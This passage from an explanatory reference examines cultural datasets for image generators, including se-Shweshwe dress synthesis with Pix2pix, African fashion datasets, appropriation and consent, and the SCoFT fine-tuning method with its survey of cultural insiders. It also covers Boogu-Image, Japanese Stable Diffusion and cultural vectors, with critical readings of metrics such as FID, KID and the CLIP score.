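The team used 400 pairs for training and 100 for testing. Their model was a modified version of Pix2pix, which Phillip Isola and colleagues introduced in 2017 for turning one kind of picture into another, such as a daytime scene into a night-time one. Pix2pix is a GAN whose generator starts from a picture. Here, the generator turns a sketch into a photograph-like image. The discriminator also receives the sketch, along with either the real photograph or the generated image.

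Two design features suit this task. The generator's skip connections carry detail from its early layers to its late ones, so the dress keeps its shape. The discriminator scores the image patch by patch and averages the results, which helps the generator reproduce the texture of the cloth accurately.

The generator also has to stay close to the real photograph:

generator loss = adversarial loss + 100 × average difference between real and generated pixels

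When Malobola used only the pixel difference, the images came out blurry, because a middle value minimises the expected error when a pixel could plausibly take several values. The adversarial loss alone gave sharp images, but many had the wrong colours in places. Using both together worked best.

The main difficulty was the small dataset. A network with tens of millions of parameters can memorise 400 photographs. If the discriminator does this, it can reject every generated image, however good, and the generator learns nothing useful. To add variety, the team randomly cropped, flipped and slightly rotated the training pictures and added specks of noise. They also changed the training in four ways.

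First, they replaced the standard adversarial loss with a hinge loss. If D is the discriminator's score for an image, its loss is:

max(0, 1 − D(real)) + max(0, 1 + D(generated))

The loss is zero once a real photograph scores above 1 and a generated one below −1. More extreme scores don't reduce it further, which is useful when the discriminator could easily learn to give all 400 photographs extreme scores.

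Second, the team used a cyclical learning rate. The learning rate controls how much the model changes at each update, and here it rose and fell repeatedly instead of staying constant. Third, they updated the model after every image, a batch size of 1. Finally, they applied spectral normalisation to the generator to limit how strongly each layer can amplify small changes in its input, and they updated the discriminator twice for each generator update.

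### FID over ten runs

The 2022 paper presents its FID results, averaged over ten runs, only as graphs. Malobola's dissertation gives numbers, though for a slightly different model that kept the standard adversarial loss. With a constant learning rate, the lowest average FID was 45.2, after 140 passes through the training data. With a learning rate that repeatedly fell and restarted, it was 37.1, after 100 passes. The confidence intervals hardly overlapped, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

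It is less clear that the restarts caused the gain. The varying learning rate ranged from 0.0003 to 0.02, always above the constant rate of 0.0002, so larger steps may explain some of the gain. However, Malobola and colleagues say their cyclical rate far outperformed the best constant rate they tried.

Batches five times as large gave a worse FID. The team suspected overfitting, but larger batches also meant only a fifth as many updates per pass. Malobola raised the learning rate to compensate, but the larger batches still did worse after 40 passes. Batch sizes of 1 and 2 gave similar results.

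The evidence on discriminator settings is inconsistent. In the paper, spectral normalisation and extra discriminator updates helped only when used together. In the dissertation, two updates instead of one lowered the FID for most of training, while four raised it by about 30%. The best settings seem to depend on the rest of the model, so a team with 500 pictures of another textile would have to run its own tests.

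FID is more reliable for comparing versions of one model than for judging image quality, because a small sample distorts every version's score in a similar way. The 37.1 also slightly overstates the model's quality, because Malobola used the test scores to decide when to stop training. Every generated dress copies the outline of a real dress in the comparison set, which should lower the distance and makes the task easier than generating a dress from scratch.

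A discriminator that judged patches 140 pixels wide, instead of the 70 that Isola and colleagues had recommended, gave a better FID with every loss function, but Malobola couldn't always see the improvement. With 70-pixel patches, none of the example images had discoloured areas.

The worst images had colours spilling into areas where the sketch was nearly empty, or involved rare colours and unusual inputs. The sketching method probably explains some of these failures. A plain sleeve comes out blank in the sketch whether it is indigo or red, so the model has no information about its colour and will tend to produce a common one. This would be a serious problem for a dressmaker, because customers care about the colour of a wedding dress and the model has no setting for it.

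### Dressmakers, wearers and weavers

Neither the paper nor the dissertation reports a trial with dressmakers or ratings from people who wear the cloth, so the idea that the tool would help someone win orders is plausible but untested. Malobola and colleagues also argue that leaving African clothes out of datasets helps to perpetuate "single stories about people and cultures", which is plausible but untested too. Like the makers of KaoKore, they didn't test whether their pictures would improve a general-purpose generator.

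Bhattacharjee, Nandi and colleagues did ask for opinions in a similar project in India. For *Handloom Design Generation Using Generative Networks* (2025), which they had presented at a conference in 2020, they photographed saris themselves because they expected web pictures to be of poor quality. They showed 53 people a mixture of real and generated designs. Participants rated 45.8% of the generated designs good and 29.7% bad, and were unsure about the rest.

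The team calls this mostly positive but gives no matching figure for the real designs. If people liked 90% of the real ones, 45.8% would be a poor result. The only detail reported about the 53 participants is their sex, so they may not have included any weavers or regular sari wearers. The dataset had more than 500 general designs but only 33 from a specific region, and the team's attempt to turn general designs into regional ones mostly changed only the colours. Taking your own photographs solves the quality problem but doesn't make regional designs easier to find.

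Craftspeople can raise problems that a rating of "good" or "bad" would miss. *LacAIDes* (2025) presents a tool for designing traditional lacquerware with built-in circuits. When users tested it, one artisan asked what would happen if it "mistakenly provides images that violate the cultural essence". The tool's models had been given a large amount of material about the craft, but the paper still concludes that artisans should be involved during development.

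A team starting today would probably fine-tune a diffusion model instead of training a GAN from scratch. *AI for Cultural Heritage Textiles* (2026) fine-tuned two, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Protogen v3.4, for ulos, the Batak cloth. Protogen's FID was about ten times lower, so the choice of starting model can matter a great deal. The paper concludes that fine-tuning can preserve the cloth's "stylistic and symbolic integrity", although FID is evidence only for the style.

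### Three African fashion datasets in one year

Malobola and colleagues describe se-Shweshwe as the first dataset of African fashion. The original workshop version of their paper appeared in 2021, and two other groups made similar claims that year. Oyewusi, Adekanmbi and colleagues wrote in *AFRIFASHION1600* that they knew of no earlier dataset of contemporary African fashion. Hacheme and Sayouti called *Neural Fashion Image Captioning* the first paper to tackle the bias by including African clothes. All three groups could have been sincere, since they were working at the same time. But the other two datasets were public by August 2022, when Malobola's dissertation repeated the claim. se-Shweshwe may still be the first dataset of shweshwe cloth.

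AFRIFASHION1600, from Data Science Nigeria in Lagos, contains 1,600 small pictures in eight classes, including *agbada*, a flowing gown that men wear over a shirt and trousers, and *gele*, a woman's head tie. A classifier trained on these pictures alone scored 40%. One first trained on ImageNet scored 84%, even though few of ImageNet's pictures come from Africa. The earlier training presumably helped because edges, folds and textures are similar enough everywhere.

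Higher accuracy on ImageNet didn't make a model better at African clothes. Of the seven pretrained models, the one strongest on ImageNet scored only 70% here, while one of the two weakest scored 84%. Oyewusi and colleagues used the same untuned settings for all seven, so tuning might change the order.

Hacheme and Sayouti tested the value of Western data more directly. Their dataset, InFashAIv1, has 15,716 items from Pinterest and Afrikrea, an online marketplace for African fashion. For the experiment they kept 8,842 pictures that each showed one person, and volunteers labelled the clothes. They combined these with 78,979 pictures from DeepFashion, a mainly Western dataset, and trained a model to write captions in a fixed form that states the person's gender, whether the garment is African or Western, and its colour, sleeve length and type.

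The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a caption's wording matches that of the correct caption, and a separate score for naming the colour. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

| Training pictures | Number | Captions, African clothes | Captions, Western clothes | Colour, African clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African only | 7,802 | 0.474 | 0.365 | 0.072 |
| Western only | 70,287 | 0.356 | 0.664 | 0.229 |
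| Western and half the African | 74,188 | 0.526 | 0.664 | 0.287 |
| Western and all the African | 78,089 | 0.530 | 0.663 | 0.296 |

Adding Western pictures raised the caption score for African clothes from 0.474 to 0.530. Adding African pictures to the Western ones barely lowered the score for Western clothes, and half of the African pictures gave nearly the whole benefit. This suggests that a few thousand pictures can be enough for a cultural dataset if they supplement a large collection instead of replacing it.

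However, the comparison is unfair to the African-only model. Every model made five passes through its own training set, so the African-only model processed about 39,000 pictures in total and the combined one about 390,000. A model trained without any African clothes was three times as good at naming their colours, which is hard to explain unless the African-only training stopped too early. Fifty passes instead of five might have closed much of the gap.

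The Western-only model was at a different disadvantage because every correct caption for an African garment contained the word "African", which did not appear in its training data. Some of the increase from 0.356 to 0.530 therefore comes from learning that word.

Even the best model scored only 0.296 on the colours of African clothes, compared with 0.732 for Western clothes. This may be partly because the caption form has room for only one colour, while many African prints have several. If so, improving the form would help more than adding pictures. The experiment tested captioning, so it doesn't establish that a generative model would benefit in the same way.

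In *AFRIGAN*, Oyewusi and Adekanmbi went on to release a GAN that generates images of contemporary African styles. *AFRIFASHION40000*, by Oyewusi, Adekanmbi and colleagues, is a sequel to the group's first dataset and contains 40,000 GAN-generated pictures in eight classes. It has 25 times as many pictures, but not necessarily more kinds of clothing, because GANs tend to leave out whatever was rare in their training data. These projects make African fashion easier to find in open datasets, which was one of their aims. Neither paper's summary mentions an evaluation by designers or wearers.

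### Algorithmic cultural appropriation

Malobola and colleagues define cultural appropriation as adapting traditional knowledge out of context, or as members of another culture using it for a new purpose. They think it does more harm when a dominant culture takes from a disadvantaged one. A generative model could make appropriation worse because it can produce designs far faster than a person, with no information about what they mean.

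One of the fashion examples in Malobola's dissertation is a 2017 Louis Vuitton menswear collection based on Basotho blankets. Its blankets sold for R33,000, compared with about R500 for the usual kind. To the Basotho, different blankets have different meanings. A woman receives one called *serope* when her first child is born, and *seana marena* belongs to the king and his chiefs. A generator trained on pictures captioned only "Basotho blanket" could easily show a new mother wearing a chief's blanket.

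se-Shweshwe itself is an awkward case for the definition. Read literally, it would also apply to the Basotho, who took up a European cloth derived from Indian cotton and gave it new uses. Few people would object to that, presumably because the Basotho weren't the more powerful side. If power is what matters, no filter can identify appropriation from the picture alone. The same generated dress might be welcome from a dressmaker in Lesotho and offensive from a fashion house in Paris.

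Ownership is just as complicated. A photograph in the dataset may involve a photographer, a dressmaker, the company that printed the cloth, and the peoples whose tradition the dress belongs to. Copyright law usually requires an identifiable author, so the photographer has a fairly clear claim and the peoples have almost none. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe this as a fundamental problem with traditional cultural expressions, the legal term for things like a community's designs, songs and dances. They ask whether a Western fashion company that uses a traditional African pattern should share the profit, but don't answer the question.

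Malobola proposes four rules for avoiding appropriation:

1. Present the origins, history and cultural significance of the clothes.
2. Use the clothes in the context they are meant for.
3. Make people from the culture the main beneficiaries of any sales.
4. Don't release a dataset if people didn't consent to its collection.

The project follows the first two fairly well, since the paper explains where the cloth comes from and the model uses it for dresses. The third remains an intention. The tool was meant to benefit informal dressmakers, but the project set up no way to pay them or give them a share.

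Malobola decided not to release the dataset, partly because of how the team had collected it. That is consistent with the fourth rule, but the rule is weak. It restricts sharing and not collecting, so a company could train a model on anyone's photographs and comply by keeping them private. It also doesn't cover releasing the trained model, which might have memorised some of the 400 training pictures. The people who sewed and photographed the dresses get no credit either way, and without the dataset, other researchers can't check the results or build a better tool.

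Oyewusi and colleagues also took their pictures from Google Images and blogs, but they released them, with a note that the images still belong to their copyright owners. The release gives students in Nigeria data to learn with, which was one of the group's aims. But the note doesn't replace the owners' permission, and the group can't control how others use the pictures. *African Gender Classification Using Clothing Identification Via Deep Learning* (2025) used the dataset to train a program that infers gender from clothes. Its labels mark African blouses as female, for example. This comes close to what Katzman and colleagues call reifying, because it treats a convention about clothes as a fact about the person wearing them.

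Generated datasets make credit even harder to trace. A picture in AFRIFASHION40000 has no photographer or dressmaker to name, although it depends on the work of many. Malobola leaves the question of how to distinguish copying from inspiration to future research, and common metrics such as FID don't help answer it. In *AI for Cultural Heritage Textiles*, the settings that gave the lowest FID also gave the least varied designs. A model that only reproduced the weavers' motifs could score very well.

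Appropriation can cause both kinds of harm described at the start of this reference. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that when AI reproduces traditional patterns without acknowledgement or payment, communities can lose income as well as recognition. The lost income is allocative harm, and it could happen even if every generated dress were accurate and respectful.

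### Documentation, licences and law

One response is to make dataset builders write down what they did. *Artsheets for Art Datasets* (Srinivasan, Denton and colleagues, 2021) provides a questionnaire for this purpose, citing cultural appropriation and representational harm as risks. *The ArtBench Dataset* (2022), a collection of 60,000 artworks for testing generative models, includes a completed form with similar questions. One question is whether the builders consulted artists, museums, Indigenous groups and others with a stake in the works, and the answer is that only the paper's authors were involved. Another is which institutional policies governed the collection, and the answer is that no such standards are available.

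These answers are honest, and they let a reader see that nobody outside the team had a say. But the form didn't stop the builders from collecting or publishing the pictures. Malobola's dissertation already discloses most of what an Artsheet would cover for se-Shweshwe, including the search terms and the concern about how the team collected the pictures. Documentation would have more effect if conferences or funders rejected datasets because of certain answers.

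A community licence goes further by setting conditions. A group could let researchers use its pictures but require payment from fashion companies or forbid certain designs. This gives the group some control before training starts, which participants in the workshops for *Beyond Bias* (2026) wanted. They thought communities should help choose the data, fine-tune the models and decide how others may use them.

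It is difficult to find someone who can sign a licence for se-Shweshwe. The Basotho, Batswana, Xhosa and Herero live in several countries, and no single body represents all of them on matters concerning the cloth. Even within one group, a dressmaker who wants more customers and an elder who wants to protect ceremonial dress could disagree about the terms. A licence also would not stop someone who ignores it and takes the pictures from Google Images.

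A smaller agreement would be easier. A team could pay 20 dressmakers for photographs of their own work, name them if they wished, and give them the finished tool. It could also recruit people from the culture to choose the pictures. Hacheme and Sayouti came closer to this by working with Afrikrea, but they don't mention whether the sellers agreed, and many of their pictures came from Pinterest.

Law could bind people who never signed an agreement, but it offers traditional designs little protection. In May 2024, the member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization adopted a treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. It requires some patent applicants to disclose the origin of such resources, which could matter for medicinal plants but not for dress designs. *Protecting Independent Local Contemporary Fashion* (Atkinson, 2024) argues that the South African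 government should declare fashion part of the country's cultural heritage to protect local designers. That might help a Johannesburg designer whose work is copied by a foreign brand, but it would not settle who should be paid when a model has learned from 500 dresses by people whose names nobody recorded.

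## CCUB and SCoFT: retraining Stable Diffusion on images chosen by cultural insiders

Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024), in *SCoFT*, asked people from five countries whether training an image generator on culturally specific pictures made it stereotype people less. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on small sets of pictures chosen by residents, then had people who knew each country rank images generated before and after fine-tuning. The earlier work on KaoKore and se-Shweshwe did not include a test of stereotyping by people from the cultures involved.

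### About 150 pictures per country

The Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB) dataset covers China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria. For each country, the team recruited at least five people who had lived there for at least five years. Each person supplied 20 to 30 pictures, either their own photographs or links found through Google, and wrote captions such as "a Korean couple in hanbok". The pictures cover nine categories: architecture, cities, clothing, the arts, food and drink, nature, people and actions, religion and festivals, and utensils and tools. Each category has a traditional and a modern part, because cultures change.

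The paper describes 150 to 200 pictures per culture, but its table lists 148 for India, 140 for Nigeria and 134 for Mexico, along with 189 for China and 162 for Korea. The small size was partly deliberate, because people can check 150 pictures one by one but not billions. It also means that a lot is left out. The Indian set has 24 pictures of clothing and eight of religion and festivals, so it could easily contain no Tamil wedding. Liu and colleagues accept that the dataset needs more rigorous checking.

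CCUB consists of captions and links to pictures, and the team doesn't own the rights to those pictures. Photographers whose work came from Google are therefore in much the same position as those whose pictures went into se-Shweshwe.

### How SCoFT trains the model

SCoFT stands for Self-Contrastive Fine-Tuning. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each country using LoRA, which trains a small correction to the model, as Sakana AI did for Evo-Ukiyoe. Training ran for 3,000 steps with one picture per step, so it went through each country's pictures roughly 16 to 22 times. It took about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

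The method combines several losses, quantities that training is meant to reduce. The first is the ordinary diffusion loss, the error in predicting the noise added to a CCUB picture.

With so few pictures, this loss alone teaches the model to copy. One CCUB caption reads "a woman is offering Chinese tea to another Chinese woman in cheongsam". After ordinary fine-tuning, that caption brought back something very close to the training picture. To discourage copying, the team used an automatic captioning program, BLIP, to write a plainer caption for the same picture, such as "two girls sitting at a table". A memorisation penalty then measures how far apart the model's noise predictions are under the two captions:

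memorisation penalty = ‖prediction with detailed caption − prediction with plain caption‖

Many different pictures would fit the plain caption, so keeping the two predictions close stops the model from linking the detailed caption to just one picture. This reduced copying modestly. The average similarity between generated images and the training pictures with the same captions, as measured by DreamSim, a visual similarity metric, fell from 0.591 to 0.550. The variety among images generated from new prompts rose more clearly, from 0.317 to 0.379.

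The penalty may remove some of the detail that residents had carefully described, because it pulls the two predictions together and the plain caption leaves out the tea and the cheongsam.

The perceptual loss compares finished images. Stable Diffusion normally works on a compressed version of an image, which makes it hard to compare what a viewer would see. SCoFT therefore adds noise to a CCUB photograph, has the current model remove it over 20 steps, and decodes the result into a normal image. Another network extracts visual features from this image and the original photograph, and the loss is the distance between the two sets of features. These features depend more on objects than on exact colours, so making a wall slightly paler barely changes the loss. The new image also keeps the photograph's layout, because the process starts from a noisy version of the photograph.

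Calculating adjustments through all 20 steps would take too much memory, so the team did it for only one step, and the first worked best. Liu and colleagues infer that the model determines cultural content early and surface appearance later. That fits how diffusion models work, since a prompt for "a bride" starts to become a white gown in the early steps.

Finally, a contrastive loss uses images generated by the original model only as examples of what to avoid. For each photograph, the team estimated the depth of the scene and used the unmodified Stable Diffusion to generate five images with the same depth, from the plain caption plus a phrase such as "in Korea". The generated images therefore have similar poses and layouts to the photograph, and differ mainly in how they depict the culture. The team discarded any that looked too much like the photograph.

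The loss is a triplet loss, so called because it compares three images:

contrastive loss = max(d(new, photograph) − λ × d(new, old) + m, 0)

Here "new" is the image from the model being trained, "old" is the image from the original model, and d is the distance between the features of two images. The weight λ sets how much the old image counts, and m is a margin. The paper calls d a similarity, but the formula only makes sense if d is a distance.

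Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 1, m is 0.2, and the new image of a Seoul street is at a distance of 0.6 from the photograph and 0.5 from the old image. The loss is then 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.3. Training can lower it by moving the new image toward the photograph and away from the old one. Once the distances are 0.4 and 0.7, the sum is −0.1, so the loss is zero and these three images stop affecting the model.

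This assumes the old image is the worse one. If Stable Diffusion had drawn an accurate picture of a market in Lagos that looked different from the photograph, training could still push the model away from that picture.

The full method adds the parts together:

total loss = 0.7 × ordinary loss + 0.3 × memorisation penalty + 0.1 × contrastive loss

The perceptual comparison is already inside the contrastive loss, as the distance between the new image and the photograph.

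### What the insiders preferred

The survey had 51 participants, each with at least five years' experience of the country whose images they judged. Liu and colleagues list 13 for Korea, 11 for China, 10 for India, 9 for Nigeria and 7 for Mexico, which adds up to only 50. Each page showed a prompt and four images in random order, one from the original model and one from each of three fine-tuned versions. Participants ranked the images from 1 (best) to 4 on how well they matched the description, how well they represented the culture, how stereotypical they were, and how offensive they were "to you personally". The survey produced 766 image comparisons.

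The table gives the average ranks. Random ranking would give every model 2.5.

| Model | Matches description | Represents culture | Least stereotypical | Least offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| Fine-tuned on CCUB with memorisation penalty | 2.57 | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| Perceptual loss added | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.30 |
| Contrastive loss added | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

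Participants ranked the first fine-tuned version as less offensive than the original 63% of the time. The version with the perceptual loss added ranked better than the first 56% of the time, and the version that also added the contrastive loss ranked better than that one 62% of the time. When the team combined the answers into one ranking per country, the order was the same everywhere except India, where the version without the contrastive loss came first. A second way of combining the answers gave the same order in all five countries.

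Of the cases so far, this is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning on a cultural dataset can reduce representational harm. But the ranks only compare the four images with each other, and one has to come last even if all of them are harmless. The averages, 1.78 for the fine-tuned model and 3.07 for the original, therefore don't show whether either model's images were offensive.

A few participants probably gave tied ranks for offensiveness, which suggests that some of the images offended nobody. If every participant had used each rank once, the four average ranks would add up to 10. For offensiveness they add up to 9.74, the lowest total of the four questions.

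In *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people from ten countries whether each image from three newer generators was inappropriate or disturbing, a question that didn't depend on comparison. Everyone answered no for every image. This doesn't show that the images were free of harm, because the researchers had reviewed them beforehand and "disturbing" is a stronger word than "stereotypical". The answer depends heavily on the question. The people who judged Gemini's images for *Back to the Communities* were asked about stereotypes and demeaning content, and they found plenty of both.

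The four columns in the table are also so similar that participants may have picked the image they liked best and ranked it first on everything. Participants were instructed to ignore distorted faces and hands when judging offensiveness and cultural representation, but not when judging stereotypes. Some of the apparent drop in stereotyping could therefore reflect a general preference for better pictures.

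Seven people can't represent Mexico, and combining their answers hides disagreement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their main method is designed to find a single consensus, so it can treat an insightful minority view as random noise. One person among the ten Indian participants with a view like that of the Dalit academic in Qadri and colleagues' study would barely have changed the result.

### How much was due to the dataset?

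The survey didn't include a model fine-tuned on CCUB with only the ordinary loss. The first fine-tuned model differed from the original in both its data and its loss, so the 63% can't be credited to CCUB by itself. The survey also didn't include a model trained on 150 pictures of Korea that an outsider had picked from Google, so we can't tell whether it mattered that residents had chosen the pictures.

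The later steps are easier to interpret because all the fine-tuned models used the same dataset. The average rank for stereotypes improved by 1.07 overall. Of that, 0.32 came with the first fine-tuned version, and the other 0.75 came from changing how the model learned from the same pictures. This split is rough because these are differences between relative ranks, but a team that used ordinary fine-tuning on a similar dataset would probably not get the full benefit.

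Participants may also have preferred the new images partly because they were flattering. The original model had often drawn run-down structures when prompted for a "traditional building", and Liu and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning tended to make images look more modern. They count this as a reduction in stereotypes, which is reasonable if the old images made a country look poorer than it is. But people asked for 20 or 30 pictures of their country may well leave out its less attractive features. The Pakistani workshop participant who wanted to keep the stray cats and electricity poles might have ranked the images differently.

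SCoFT is also designed for prompts that name a culture. Liu and colleagues treat varied output from general prompts as a separate goal, for which they offer only some example images of "a photo of a person". A model that draws a better "street in Nigeria" may still draw an American street when the prompt names no country.

### Why the CLIP score fell

The automatic scores conflicted. The team measured KID, where lower is better, against both CCUB test pictures and the mostly Western COCO dataset.

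| Score | Original model | Full SCoFT |
|---|---|---|
| KID against CCUB (× 1,000) | 30.4 | 19.6 |
| KID against COCO (× 1,000) | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| CLIP score | 0.813 | 0.799 |

A developer who looked only at the last two rows would have kept the original model, even though participants preferred the new one on every question. Liu and colleagues attribute this to biases that CLIP shares with Stable Diffusion. If both learned from the web that Nigerian streets are dusty, CLIP will give a high score to an image of a dusty street.

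The survey's first column provides the best evidence against the CLIP score. Participants ranked the images by how well they matched their descriptions, which is what the score is meant to measure. They ranked the full SCoFT model first and the original last, the reverse of CLIP's order.

Still, the CLIP score fell only slightly, and not for every country. It dropped from 0.773 to 0.753 for India but rose from 0.819 to 0.829 for Mexico. The memorisation penalty may explain part of the drop, since it lowered the CLIP score from 0.824 to 0.814 in a separate test. An early version of the paper concludes that the CLIP score is not an appropriate measure of cultural competence. The published version says only that the results suggest this, which fits the evidence better.

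KID isn't a reliable replacement. It scores images on how closely they resemble CCUB, which favors models trained on CCUB. It also improved much more for India (from 40.0 to 18.3) than for Mexico (from 25.8 to 24.4), even though participants in both countries ranked the original model last.

Bayramli and colleagues compared other automatic scores with people's ratings of how closely generated images resembled real ones. The correlations were −0.11 for FID, −0.14 for LPIPS and 0.05 for SSIM. Perfect agreement would be −1 for FID and LPIPS, which measure distance (perceptual distance, for LPIPS), and 1 for SSIM, which measures structural similarity. They then trained their own measure on human ratings, and its correlation was 0.18, which is better but still weak. They didn't test the CLIP score.

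Researchers continue to report automatic scores for cultural fine-tuning. *K-StyleLoRA* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports a "Cultural Similarity Score" of 0.274 for its model for Korean images, compared with 0.250 for the unmodified generator, SDXL. The score does not measure whether Koreans would notice or welcome this 9.6% improvement.

### Newer generators

The evidence suggests that the problem SCoFT addresses persists in models newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Bayramli and colleagues tested SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev on 50 landmarks, garments and dishes from each of ten countries. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well images matched the description, FLUX.1-dev averaged 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing and 1.55 for Korean food. The United States and Britain had the highest averages.

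Only three people judged each country's images, and judges from different countries may have used the scale differently. The pattern also doesn't closely match countries' wealth or online presence. Korea did well on architecture with some models, and China was often near the bottom.

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) reports similar failures for stories set in Korea. Some images had Western people or backgrounds, others were overly traditional, and a character in "a designer dress" sometimes appeared in a wedding dress. FLUX.1-dev and SDXL made these mistakes especially often and sometimes produced Japanese-style images.

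So newer models still have room for improvement, but SCoFT may not produce the same gains on them, because its contrastive loss depends on the original model's mistakes and a newer model makes different ones.

### Boogu-Image and the case for changing pretraining

*Boogu-Image-0.1* argues that fine-tuning comes too late, because pretraining, the first and largest stage, fixes cultural associations that later training barely changes. The model still tended to draw Western faces, streets and clothes after fine-tuning that included a large, high-quality Chinese dataset.

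Their main example is a prompt for a street photograph of an elderly scavenger, with a bin and a traffic light. Most of the images looked Western whether they wrote the prompt in English or Chinese. They say the pattern held when they varied the random starting noise, but they only show examples and don't report how often it happened. They also didn't train a second model with more Chinese pictures in pretraining, so their proposed remedy is untested.

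Different prompts may explain why this result seems to contradict SCoFT, which changed a model's output with fewer than 200 pictures per country. SCoFT's prompts named a country, while the scavenger prompt didn't. Fine-tuning could improve what a model draws for "a street in China" without changing what it draws for "a street".

Other results in the Boogu-Image report support this reading. Asked for "a sixty-year-old Chinese woman", the model drew one, and its developers thought she looked more natural than the heavily made-up women drawn by two competing models. Later training also taught the model to write unfamiliar Chinese characters after about 300 exposures to each, and to draw a volunteer it had never seen after about 4,500 exposures with captions in the language of the prompt. Fine-tuning therefore has more than a superficial effect when a prompt names something specific, but what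 the model draws by default seems harder to change.

It isn't obvious that a prompt in Chinese should produce a Chinese street. The two versions of the scavenger prompt mean the same thing, so one might expect a model that handles both languages well to treat them alike. A user in Chengdu could reasonably feel ignored by such a model, though a Chinese speaker in Toronto might not mind.

*Where Culture Fades*, which blames weak activation more than missing knowledge, is closer to SCoFT's position. Its dataset, CultureBench, sets aside 70% of its images for training models and small add-ons. Two AI models score each generated image by assigning it to a region or labelling it unrecognisable. In a pilot study, these labels agreed closely with people's. But an image can be easy to place because it is a cliché, so adding red lanterns to every street scene would probably raise the score for China.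 SCoFT's survey asked about stereotypes directly, so it could at least have detected this problem.

### Japanese Stable Diffusion and 100 million captions

One option between fine-tuning on 150 pictures and training a completely new model is to fine-tune on a very large national dataset. *Release of Pre-Trained Models for the Japanese Language* (Sawada, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Tokyo company rinna did this for Japanese Stable Diffusion, released in 2022. Rinna started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, as SCoFT did, but used about 100 million images with Japanese captions.

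The researchers trained the model in two stages, first changing only the text encoder, which interprets the prompt, and then also training the part that draws the image. They tested it with the prompt "salary man, oil painting". "Salary man" is a Japanese term for an office worker, formed from English words. The original model misinterpreted the prompt. After the first stage, the model drew Western-looking men in suits, and after the second, the men looked Japanese.

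This shows that a model can link a word to the right concept and still draw that concept the way its old data depicted it. It also suggests that fine-tuning can shift a default, because the prompt didn't mention Japan. One difference from Boogu-Image may be that all the captions in rinna's fine-tuning data were Japanese, while Boogu-Image still served both Chinese and English users. A model can adopt one country's defaults more easily when it only has to serve that country.

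However, the evidence comes from a single prompt, and Sawada and colleagues report no survey of Japanese viewers. Paintings of men in suits are weak support for their conclusion that the model is consistent with "Japanese cultural identity". The salaryman is also a stereotype of Japan, so drawing one correctly doesn't show that the model stereotypes less. Judging success by whether faces look Japanese, or Western in the case of Boogu-Image, comes close to what Katzman and colleagues call reifying.

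Because 100 million pictures were too many to check by hand, Sawada and colleagues used another of their models to remove those that didn't seem to match their captions. They had trained that filter on English captions translated into Japanese, because they had no large Japanese dataset. It may therefore have been worst at recognising the pictures most specific to Japan, much as CLIP discarded captions in languages it handled poorly.

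Liu and colleagues object to this approach mainly because most cultures don't have enough pictures online. How serious that problem is depends on the language. About 36 million of Google DeepMind's 100 billion image-text pairs are in Telugu, which might be enough for a Telugu model if its developers had access to them and could afford the training. For a language with a thousandth as many captions, or 36,000, a small set chosen by its speakers would be much more realistic.

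Several national projects focus on Korea. *KoDi* (Jung, Lee and Choi, 2025) presents a Korean diffusion model intended to handle bilingual prompts and depict culture faithfully. KAIST MLP Lab (2026), a Korean university group, went further by training the image generator KORMo-VL-Diffusion from scratch with a high proportion of pictures of Korean daily life. This approach is close to what the Boogu-Image developers recommend. The group ran short of graphics processors and released an intermediate version.

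Cost will probably determine whether many groups add cultural images during pretraining or fine-tuning. Boogu-Image's developers put the theoretical cost of training their base model at about $400,000, which they consider cheap, whereas SCoFT takes an afternoon on one processor. A fair test would include the same Korean pictures in one model's pretraining data and another's fine-tuning data, then ask Koreans to judge the images each model generates from prompts that name Korea and prompts that don't.

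## Cultural vectors: real photographs against synthetic images as training data

SCoFT relied on residents to choose and caption photographs of their own countries. An image generator could supply training pictures faster and more cheaply. In *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on real photographs of life in 16 countries and, separately, on synthetic images of the same countries from newer generators. The synthetic images worked better. However, the photographs in this test were probably much worse than a careful project could collect, so the result may not weaken the general case for collecting cultural photographs.

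### Adding a culture to a model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the many millions of numbers that determine its output. A cultural vector is the list of those changes:

cultural vector = fine-tuned weights − original weights

To use it, a developer adds it back to the original weights, multiplied by a chosen strength:

new weights = original weights + strength × cultural vector

A strength of 0 gives the original model and a strength of 1 gives the ordinary fine-tuned one. If training on pictures of Turkey moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.60, a strength of 0.7 would set it to 0.57. A strength of 2 would set it to 0.70, beyond its fine-tuned value. Changing the strength requires no further training.

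The team made one vector per country. Training ran for 1,500 steps with four images per step. Each country had about 100 synthetic images, so training used each one roughly 60 times. It changed the part of the model that removes noise and left the part that interprets the prompt unchanged.

### Two benchmarks and one score

Three of the four researchers had already built one of the benchmarks, CULTIVate. It covers 576 social activities in 16 countries, including greetings, games, dances, meals and weddings (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, *Culture in Action*, 2025). The three chose activities because a picture can contain the right objects and still show people doing the wrong thing with them. An activity can also have several correct versions. For example, a family eating at home in Iran might sit at a table or around a cloth on the floor.

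The other benchmark, *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), contains 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries. Three people from the relevant country rated each of the 3,637 generated images. In 44% of the ratings, they judged the image less than a full match. Some images lacked things the prompt had named, and others lacked things that only someone who knew the culture would expect, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding.

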